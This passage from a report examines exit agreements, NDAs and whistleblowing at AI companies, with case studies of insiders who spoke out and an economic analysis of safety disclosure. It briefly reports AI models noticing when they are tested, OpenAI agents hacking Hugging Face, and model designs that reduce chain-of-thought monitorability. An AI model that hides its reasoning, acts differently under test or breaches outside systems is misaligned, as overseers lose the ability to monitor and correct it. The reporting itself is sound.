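In a response on 18 May, Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024). He apologised, wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and offered to fix the agreement of any former employee who contacted him. In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

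These accounts are hard to reconcile with the signatures. Kwon had signed the letter that set out the threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers 13 months before his apology. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Chief executives do not always read every clause of the long documents that lawyers draft for them to sign, so Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to know.

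Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to give their views on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In a declaration to the court, one of them, Todor Markov, disputed Altman's account of what Altman had known. Regardless of who knew, OpenAI was still pressing people to sign the agreements in the spring of 2024.

### The release of May 2024 and its gaps

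On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of them from those clauses. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reported that the message also covered non-solicitation terms, which stop people from recruiting former colleagues. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry".

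The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Piper said this exception applied to OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. People need bargaining power to get a mutual clause, so the exception probably applies mostly to senior figures, who also tend to know the most.

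Accounts differed on how many people OpenAI had released. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, found only five who had publicly reported their release, and suggested that OpenAI had left some people out. Piper was confident that it had not. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that they were free. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email. Earlier signers did not reliably receive it but could get released by asking. Her evidence is better than a count of public announcements, because people could contact her anonymously and many had reasons not to announce anything.

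OpenAI's emails told some former employees that it "is releasing" them from the agreement and others that it "does not intend to enforce" it. One recipient pointed out that the original contract could only be changed in writing signed by both parties. A court might well hold OpenAI to a written promise that people had relied on, but former employees would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

Another former employee noticed that his email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he thought he could not say he had been released. He asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission, and it agreed.

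OpenAI was vaguer about share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. That statement covered people who had joined a competitor, but it did not address those who had refused to sign or who criticised the company. The release also did not change the ordinary NDAs that staff sign when they join, so former employees who were now free to criticise OpenAI still could not disclose the confidential test results behind their criticism.

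### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. On 1 July they sent a letter urging the agency's chair to enforce its rules, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They objected that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award. The SEC later penalised Foot Locker for requiring a similar waiver, so at least that part of the complaint had a solid legal basis.

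OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

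Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked for copies of any revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of OpenAI in that time, all within two weeks. The number of requests would have been especially useful for showing whether staff were asking permission to talk to regulators and how often OpenAI refused.

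The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over these agreements by late 2026. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so it may have found nothing or dropped the matter, or it may still be investigating.

### Agreements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

#### Anthropic's severance terms

After the reports about OpenAI, people asked whether its competitors used similar clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an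 agreement was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disputed that last remark. He replied to McCandlish that the agreements he had seen were clear and explicitly barred people from mentioning the non-disparagement clause. In a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement of this kind. He confirmed that everyone could now talk about having signed one, but said Anthropic would still honour its mutual agreements.

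Start-ups commonly put both clauses in their severance agreements, and an Anthropic employee who refused to sign lost an extra payment, not shares she had already earned. That is much less coercive than OpenAI's terms, but a secret non-disparagement clause misleads outsiders in the same way at either company. If a former employee advises a government on AI and never criticises Anthropic, officials can't tell whether she admires the company or has promised to keep quiet.

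#### Google DeepMind's non-compete terms

The best-known restriction on Google DeepMind staff in Britain is the non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that the company had bound some staff to non-competes lasting up to a year and paid them during that time. California voids most such clauses.

Google has an ordinary commercial reason for these terms, since a researcher's technical knowledge becomes less useful to a competitor after a year. The terms don't forbid criticism of the company, but they might discourage someone from resigning over safety, because she could not immediately join a more careful company. If she stayed on Google's payroll while she waited, she would also still have many of an employee's duties to it.

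#### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has tried to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had signed the agreement, was a policy director at Facebook (now Meta) until 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's executives of misconduct. Meta asked an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who takes the place of a court, to stop her.

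Within days of the book's release, the arbitrator told her to stop disparaging Meta and stop publishing or distributing the book, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and many former colleagues disputed her account. But her publisher pointed out that the order did not mention the book's claims. Under a non-disparagement clause, Meta did not need to prove her wrong. The publisher said the order did not affect it and kept promoting the book.

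Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026, arguing that it had violated her right to free speech (Berg 2026, *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). On 4 September a federal judge declined to free her to promote the book, ruling that she had waited too long to challenge the arbitrator's interim order, having taken part in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*).

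Sources differ on when she agreed to the clause. Her publisher said it was part of a severance agreement, while *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she signed it when she joined. Meta's reliance on the payout fits the publisher's version better.

Wynn-Williams's book is mostly about social media, and she did not work on AI safety. But an engineer at an AI company could reasonably conclude from her case that a company may enforce such a clause eight years after an employee leaves. In late 2026, she described the effect on her: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

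### How a threat can deter without being carried out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, refused to sign the exit papers. He believed he would lose his vested equity as a result, which he put at "about 85 percent of my family's net worth at least". OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity units, but he could not have known that when he decided. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, which he later did, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

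A calculation shows why most people in his position would sign and then keep quiet. An employee's expected cost of speaking is the value of her equity multiplied by her estimate of the chance of losing it. Suppose her family has $2 million, of which 85%, or $1.7 million, is OpenAI equity. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that criticism will cost her the equity, her expected loss is 0.05 × $1.7 million = $85,000. She would face this expected loss even if OpenAI had privately decided never to enforce the clause, because she has to act on her own estimate.

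This understates the deterrent, since most families would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing most of what they own. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth hurts them equally whether they are rich or poor. On that assumption, a family with wealth *W* and a share *s* of it at risk would pay up to *W* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*p*] to avoid a probability *p* of losing that share. If *W* is $2 million, *s* is 0.85 and *p* is 0.05, this is about $181,000, more than twice the expected loss.

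| Believed chance of losing the equity | Expected loss on $1.7 million | What the cautious family would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $85,000 | $181,000 |
| 10% | $170,000 | $346,000 |
| 25% | $425,000 | $755,000 |

The chances in the table are invented, and nobody has measured what OpenAI's staff believed. But several features of the exit papers would have raised their estimates. A seven-day deadline left little time for a lawyer to explain that a court might refuse to enforce the clause. The secrecy term kept employees from learning from one another that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity. The calculation leaves out the unlimited damages a signer might owe.

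The amount at stake varies widely between people. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, so he had no vested Anthropic shares that anyone could threaten to take away. He did give up the shares he would have received two months later.

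Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, reported that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares, which he cannot sell until after the company's stock-market listing and a further waiting period. Within a day he was publicly calling the leading AI companies overvalued. If he had seen a 5% chance that OpenAI would punish him by taking away the shares, his expected loss would have been $35,000. Perhaps he thought the chance was close to zero after the 2024 release, or perhaps he didn't mind the risk. His criticism was about money rather than safety, and he could make it without revealing confidential test results.

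### How many people the agreements silenced

The leaked papers show what OpenAI demanded, what it threatened and whose names were on the documents. By one estimate, more than 500 people signed and may have been bound, but some may have had no criticism to make and others may not have noticed the clause. One former employee who signed had assumed the clause could not cover true or reasonable statements.

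A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR had sold all their shares the year before the story broke, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that the company could take shares back. As far as they could recall, fear of a financial penalty never affected their decisions, but they did want a reputation for honouring agreements they had signed. They thought three other pressures did more to deter researchers from criticising AI companies over safety. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything people had seen inside the company. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

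If that account is typical, OpenAI's withdrawal of the clause would have freed people to express opinions without revealing much new safety information. Piper said that the overwhelming majority of those who received the release email made no immediate public comment. This is consistent with that view but is weak evidence for it, because some of them may have doubted that the release was binding, and Hilton thought that most people weren't inclined to criticise a former employer anyway. But the open letter from 13 current and former AI workers appeared 12 days after the release. The release may have encouraged some of them to sign, though the publicity around OpenAI's papers made it a good time to publish in any case.

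## What happened to AI company insiders who spoke out

Some insiders at AI companies have spoken out despite contracts and unvested shares. Twelve cases between 2020 and October 2026, each involving one person or a group, show what insiders disclosed and how companies responded. In three cases, an insider made public a specific safety fact, meaning a claim about a particular product, test, incident or safeguard that someone with the company's records could check. In six, the insider gave only a general warning, meaning a judgement about risk or a company's priorities that no single record could prove or disprove. The other three are mixed.

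### Cases up to 2024

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper drew on published research and disclosed no secrets. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. The company said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. The paper was published in 2021.

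In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was unclear at the time what they had supposedly leaked. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI could not stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and had sent it to board members after a serious security incident. By his account OpenAI formally warned him for doing so, and cited the memo again when it fired him. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had checked for sensitive details and shared with three outside researchers for comments.

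OpenAI said Aschenbrenner's security concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputed many of his claims. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. The report supports his claim that there had been a serious incident, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI fired him.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risk, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do.

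Daniel Kokotajlo is best known for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers and for his general warnings, but he also disclosed a specific fact that Microsoft could check against its own records. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after looking into it further.

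William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the full exchange, which also included former insiders from Google and Meta. According to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, Saunders said that for long periods, security flaws would have let employees bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI's security staff could confirm or refute this claim, and a thief would learn little from it. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would claim to be improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

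Suchir Balaji, who had helped gather training data for GPT-4, left OpenAI in August 2024. That October he told the New York Times that the company had broken the law by training its models on copyrighted material, and he published his legal argument. OpenAI replied that the law permitted its use of publicly available data. Outsiders already knew roughly what OpenAI trained on, so Balaji mainly added the opinion of someone who had done the work. He died that November. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

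### Meta's researchers on child safety

In 2025, Meta researchers took documents to Congress and alleged that the company had suppressed research on dangers to children in its virtual-reality products. Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit, represented them. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10. According to Sattizahn, a manager then had the recording and the written notes deleted.

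Meta said that the researchers had combined a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also argued that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules might explain why a manager would delete the recording, but they don't obviously prevent a company from keeping an anonymous note that such approaches happen.

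A leak to Reuters in August 2025 revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not name its source, and the correction did not depend on the source's reputation because Meta could not deny its own text.

Insiders can probably disclose facts like these more easily than the results of a dangerous-capability test. Many laws already protect children, so a researcher can more easily connect her report to a suspected violation. A competitor also learns nothing useful from the chatbot rules.

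### Resignations from safety teams in 2026

In February 2026, several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned that month and said that the world was in "peril", a general warning about much more than one company's models.

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July over a deal Google had signed with the Pentagon, which he wrote lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that before quitting, he gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Both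 sides could be right, because a company can oppose a use without having a contract that forbids it. Anyone with the full contract could check Turner's claim, which is about what a customer may do with the technology, not how a model behaves.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". His post had more than 115 million views within days. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers express this fear more openly in private than in the press.

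Some headlines exaggerated his time at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years at the lab, but he had spent only four months there and the rest of the three years at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would later, since companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them. That claim could be checked, but he gave no test results, and researchers had already published similar findings.

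Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still held OpenAI equity and publicly accused OpenAI as well, which suggests that he either didn't expect OpenAI to retaliate or was willing to take the risk.

Anthropic did not dispute the core of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for the problem. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered the risk from present models low. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the company had recently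 said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

Hubinger's reply shows that a senior Anthropic employee can publicly predict a serious chance of human extinction. But the company has made similar predictions since its founding, and such warnings fit its public image. Anthropic would find it harder to tolerate an employee who published evidence that the company had ignored a failed test.

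Days after Coxon's posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development should slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). On 12 September Altman also promised outside evaluators more access. Coxon probably hastened these statements, but he was not the only cause. METR's August report on how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had shaken Coxon himself, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. His general warning thus drew on specific facts that OpenAI had let an outside group investigate and publish.

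### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for governments to slow down AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of all frontier developers. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI. That is about one in ten of its employees if the company still had roughly 4,000, and a smaller share if it had grown.

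Hundreds of employees could publicly call for slower AI development, and the heads of two of the largest developers, Amodei and Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing after Coxon resigned. This is evidence of freedom to speak, since in most industries a company would be unhappy if a tenth of its staff asked the government to slow down its main product.

However, signing was safer than most other ways of speaking out. The signatories disclosed no confidential information, so their NDAs hardly mattered. They also proposed a rule for all companies, which an executive can support without admitting that his own company has done anything wrong. A company that fears losing ground if it slows down alone might even welcome such a rule. Their numbers also protected them, since no company could dismiss hundreds of skilled employees without seriously harming itself. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the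 ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to staff pressure partly because they fear being unable to hire and keep the people they need.

The letter is weak evidence of how freely an engineer acting alone can reveal that a particular model failed a particular test. The other 90% didn't necessarily disagree with it, either. Some may have thought a slowdown was a bad idea, others may have agreed but worried about their careers, and some may never have seen the letter.

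### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang is the most disputed case. All three worked on safety and had publicly criticised the direction of AI development while at OpenAI. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so.

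Their main concern was monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2026 researchers debated new designs that might let models reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

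On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The company began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

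The researchers say they got no written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled. Each of them reports a different spoken reason:

- Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
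- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets.
- Wang says that OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting, asked the company's technical staff to remove it, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes.

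In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

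OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. The company described to Fortune a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, and that the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

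OpenAI's account has some support. The three had criticised the company openly, and hundreds of colleagues had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so they are unlikely to have been fired for public criticism alone. Model designs are also among the most valuable secrets in the industry. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but it too excluded model architectures from what its employees should share. Disappearing messages are common among people who care about security, as Korbak said, but they prevent an employer from checking what its staff have told an outsider.

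The researchers can reply that OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that they gave away. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Wiblin thinks the reasons the three say they were given are weak, and suspects a pretext because the reasons differ even though the three were fired at the same time. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

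The case is hard to judge partly because Greenblatt had several roles. He was a senior researcher at another organisation, he had publicly urged an investigation, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs. An employee could have had permission to discuss the logs with him as METR's contractor, but not the design of an unreleased model. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone shared more than they were allowed to without seeing the messages and the policies in force at the time. OpenAI may also have sincerely believed there had been a breach and been glad to see three people go who kept pressing for more outside access.

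A similar ambiguity arose at Google in 2021, when the company fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the ethics team with Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. An employee who collects evidence against her employer often breaks an information policy, and the employer can dismiss her for that breach whatever its real motive.

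OpenAI did not explain its reasons, so its remaining staff have to guess which conduct was the offence. That uncertainty may have had a stronger chilling effect than a clear statement of the violation would have.

OpenAI said it agreed with the three on preserving monitorability and was still committed to outside assessors. In October it announced that it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) used the firings to argue that AI companies cannot safely police themselves. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its latest models until independent oversight exists.

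### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, former insiders Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified to the New York City Council. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development. Most of their reported testimony was general, and they had said much of it before.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also testified under oath. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said they agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026). SpaceXAI did not appear even after a subpoena.

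Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she did not know and that it did not matter, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer could hardly have given a better-founded number, because no company has a record of the true probability. A council that wants safety information would do better to ask what a company's latest dangerous-capability test found, since a witness under oath would then have to give the result, refuse, or promise to find out.

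According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer was also asked about the dismissed researchers and said that she had not taken part in the decision and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. A company can send a witness who doesn't know the answer, which limits what lawmakers can learn even from sworn testimony.

### Specific facts and general warnings compared

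| Insider | What they disclosed | Route | Kind | Company's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of language models, from published research | Academic paper | General | Told her to withdraw it; says she resigned | The paper appeared in 2021 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak protection against theft, and a security incident | Memo to directors, then a podcast | Mixed | Fired him over an alleged leak | The press reported a 2023 hack |
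| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety came second to products | Resignation posts | General | Altman agreed there was more to do | News coverage |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 test in India without a board's approval | Newspaper | Specific | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft later confirmed it |
| William Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Flaws that would have let staff steal GPT-4 | Senate testimony | Specific | No known action against him | News coverage |
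| Suchir Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | Training on copyrighted material | Newspaper and essay | Mixed | Said the law permits it | More debate on fair use |
| Researchers at Meta, 2025 | Documents on children in virtual reality | Congress, with lawyers | Specific | Called the account false | Senate hearing |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | The world is in peril | Public resignation | General | No known action against him | News coverage |
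| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Pentagon deal without binding limits | Petition and proposal, then a blog post | Mixed | Said it still opposes the uses he fears | News coverage |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | AI development is too fast | Open letter | General | Two chief executives endorsed the idea | Wider support for a slowdown |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | AI companies are racing and could cause extinction | Posts, press, council hearing | General | A senior colleague agreed | Executives backed a slowdown |
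| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Models are becoming harder to monitor | Internal debate, then an open letter | General | Fired them for mishandling information | Letter from House Democrats |

Only a quarter of these cases clearly include a specific safety fact. The share rises to half if all the mixed cases count as specific, but that is generous, because Balaji wrote about copyright and Turner wrote about a contract.

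Kokotajlo and Saunders spoke after leaving OpenAI, about things that had happened while they were there. None of the twelve publicly disclosed a dangerous test result before the model's release, when the information would have been most useful. The closest were anonymous sources, such as those who told Axios in late 2026 about unreleased models that were hard to control, and whoever told The Information about Astra. A company can call an anonymous source's report confused without having to answer a named witness.

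Fear of breaking an NDA is one plausible reason for this pattern, since a general warning rarely requires confidential documents. OpenAI dismissed four of the people in the table, each time citing their handling of information rather than their opinions. There is no public record of an AI company suing any of the twelve over what they disclosed.

Another explanation is that many insiders have nothing damning to reveal. Coxon worried about what companies would do with future systems and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. His warning may have been a complete account of what he believed. A regulator who questioned him in private might learn more about how Anthropic works but would not necessarily uncover a violation.

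Specific facts led to more definite corrections than general warnings did. Microsoft changed its account of the India test, and Meta rewrote its chatbot rules after the leak to Reuters. General warnings reached more people and may have changed whole companies' positions, but outsiders can't easily check whether an executive who agrees to "slow down" has done so. Documents don't always settle a dispute either, as when Meta accused the researchers of choosing their examples selectively.

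### Why the visible cases can mislead

Because only insiders who spoke are visible, the mix of warnings in these cases can't show how much safety information others are holding back.

Suppose 1,000 employees are worried about their companies' models. In one scenario, 50 of them know a specific damaging fact and the other 950 have only a general concern. If each has a 2% chance of speaking publicly, one person reveals a specific fact and 19 give general warnings. In a second scenario, 250 know a damaging fact, but fear of a lawsuit cuts their chance of speaking to 0.4%, while the other 750 each have a chance of about 2.5%. The public again hears one specific fact and about 19 general warnings, although five times as many people know something damaging.

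The cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often companies retaliate. Newspapers are more likely to cover a researcher's dismissal than a manager who listens, so the cases may overstate the risk of speaking out. They may also understate it, because a company can pass someone over for promotion without outsiders noticing, or settle with them in return for silence. In other industries, surveys that include people who stayed silent can give better estimates.

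The twelve cases probably also overrepresent people with unusual resources. AI researchers with scarce skills can find new jobs quickly, and those who held equity at an earlier employer, as Coxon did, can more easily afford to give up shares at the next. Contractors who label training data or test chatbots for low pay also see failures, but none of the cases centres on a contractor like this.

Some earlier cases at OpenAI may never have become public. Wang wrote after her dismissal that she and her two colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out" under suspicious circumstances. She did not name the others, and OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

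## What AI companies publish about safety, and what they hold back

Insiders have rarely made specific test results public, so most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from the company that made it. An NDA doesn't stop a company from publishing its own findings, and whether it does so depends largely on what it expects customers, competitors, attackers and courts to do with them.

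### When silence gives a company away

Companies might reveal bad news even if no law requires it, according to an argument economists call unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. The argument assumes that companies can stay silent but can't lie, and that customers know every company has a result.

Suppose five AI companies have tested their models for safety and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model scored the average, 60. The companies with 100 and 80 can charge more by publishing. Customers then know that the other three average 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. That leaves two companies with an average of 30, so the one with 40 publishes. Customers can now work out that the last company scored 20.

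Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that the argument fails if customers can't tell whether a company has a result to hide. If there are also five companies that never ran the test, whose models also average 60, and the companies with 40 and 20 stay silent, the seven silent companies average (5 × 60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 7, or about 51. The company with 60 still gains by publishing, but the company with 40 would lose 11 points, so it doesn't publish. Customers undervalue the untested companies by about 9 points because they can't distinguish them from companies hiding low scores.

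Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI company has run on a new model, so a missing result could mean that the test went badly, that nobody ran it, or that it isn't finished. A company can also decide not to run a test because it fears the result.

Publishing may also harm a company even when its results are good, a case that Robert Verrecchia analysed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose all five original companies have results again, but publishing does each of them harm equivalent to 25 points because competitors learn from the details. The companies with 100 and 80 still publish. The company with 60 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 35, whereas customers value it at 40 if it is silent along with the bottom two. Customers then can't tell a fairly safe company from a dangerous one.

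People may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some players decided whether to show a number to others, who earned money by guessing it. Players often hid low numbers, and the guessers overestimated them. Customers of an AI company have a harder task, since they don't know what numbers exist.

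### The case for withholding

In the example, nobody could misuse a score. A real safety finding often comes with details that a competitor or a criminal could use.

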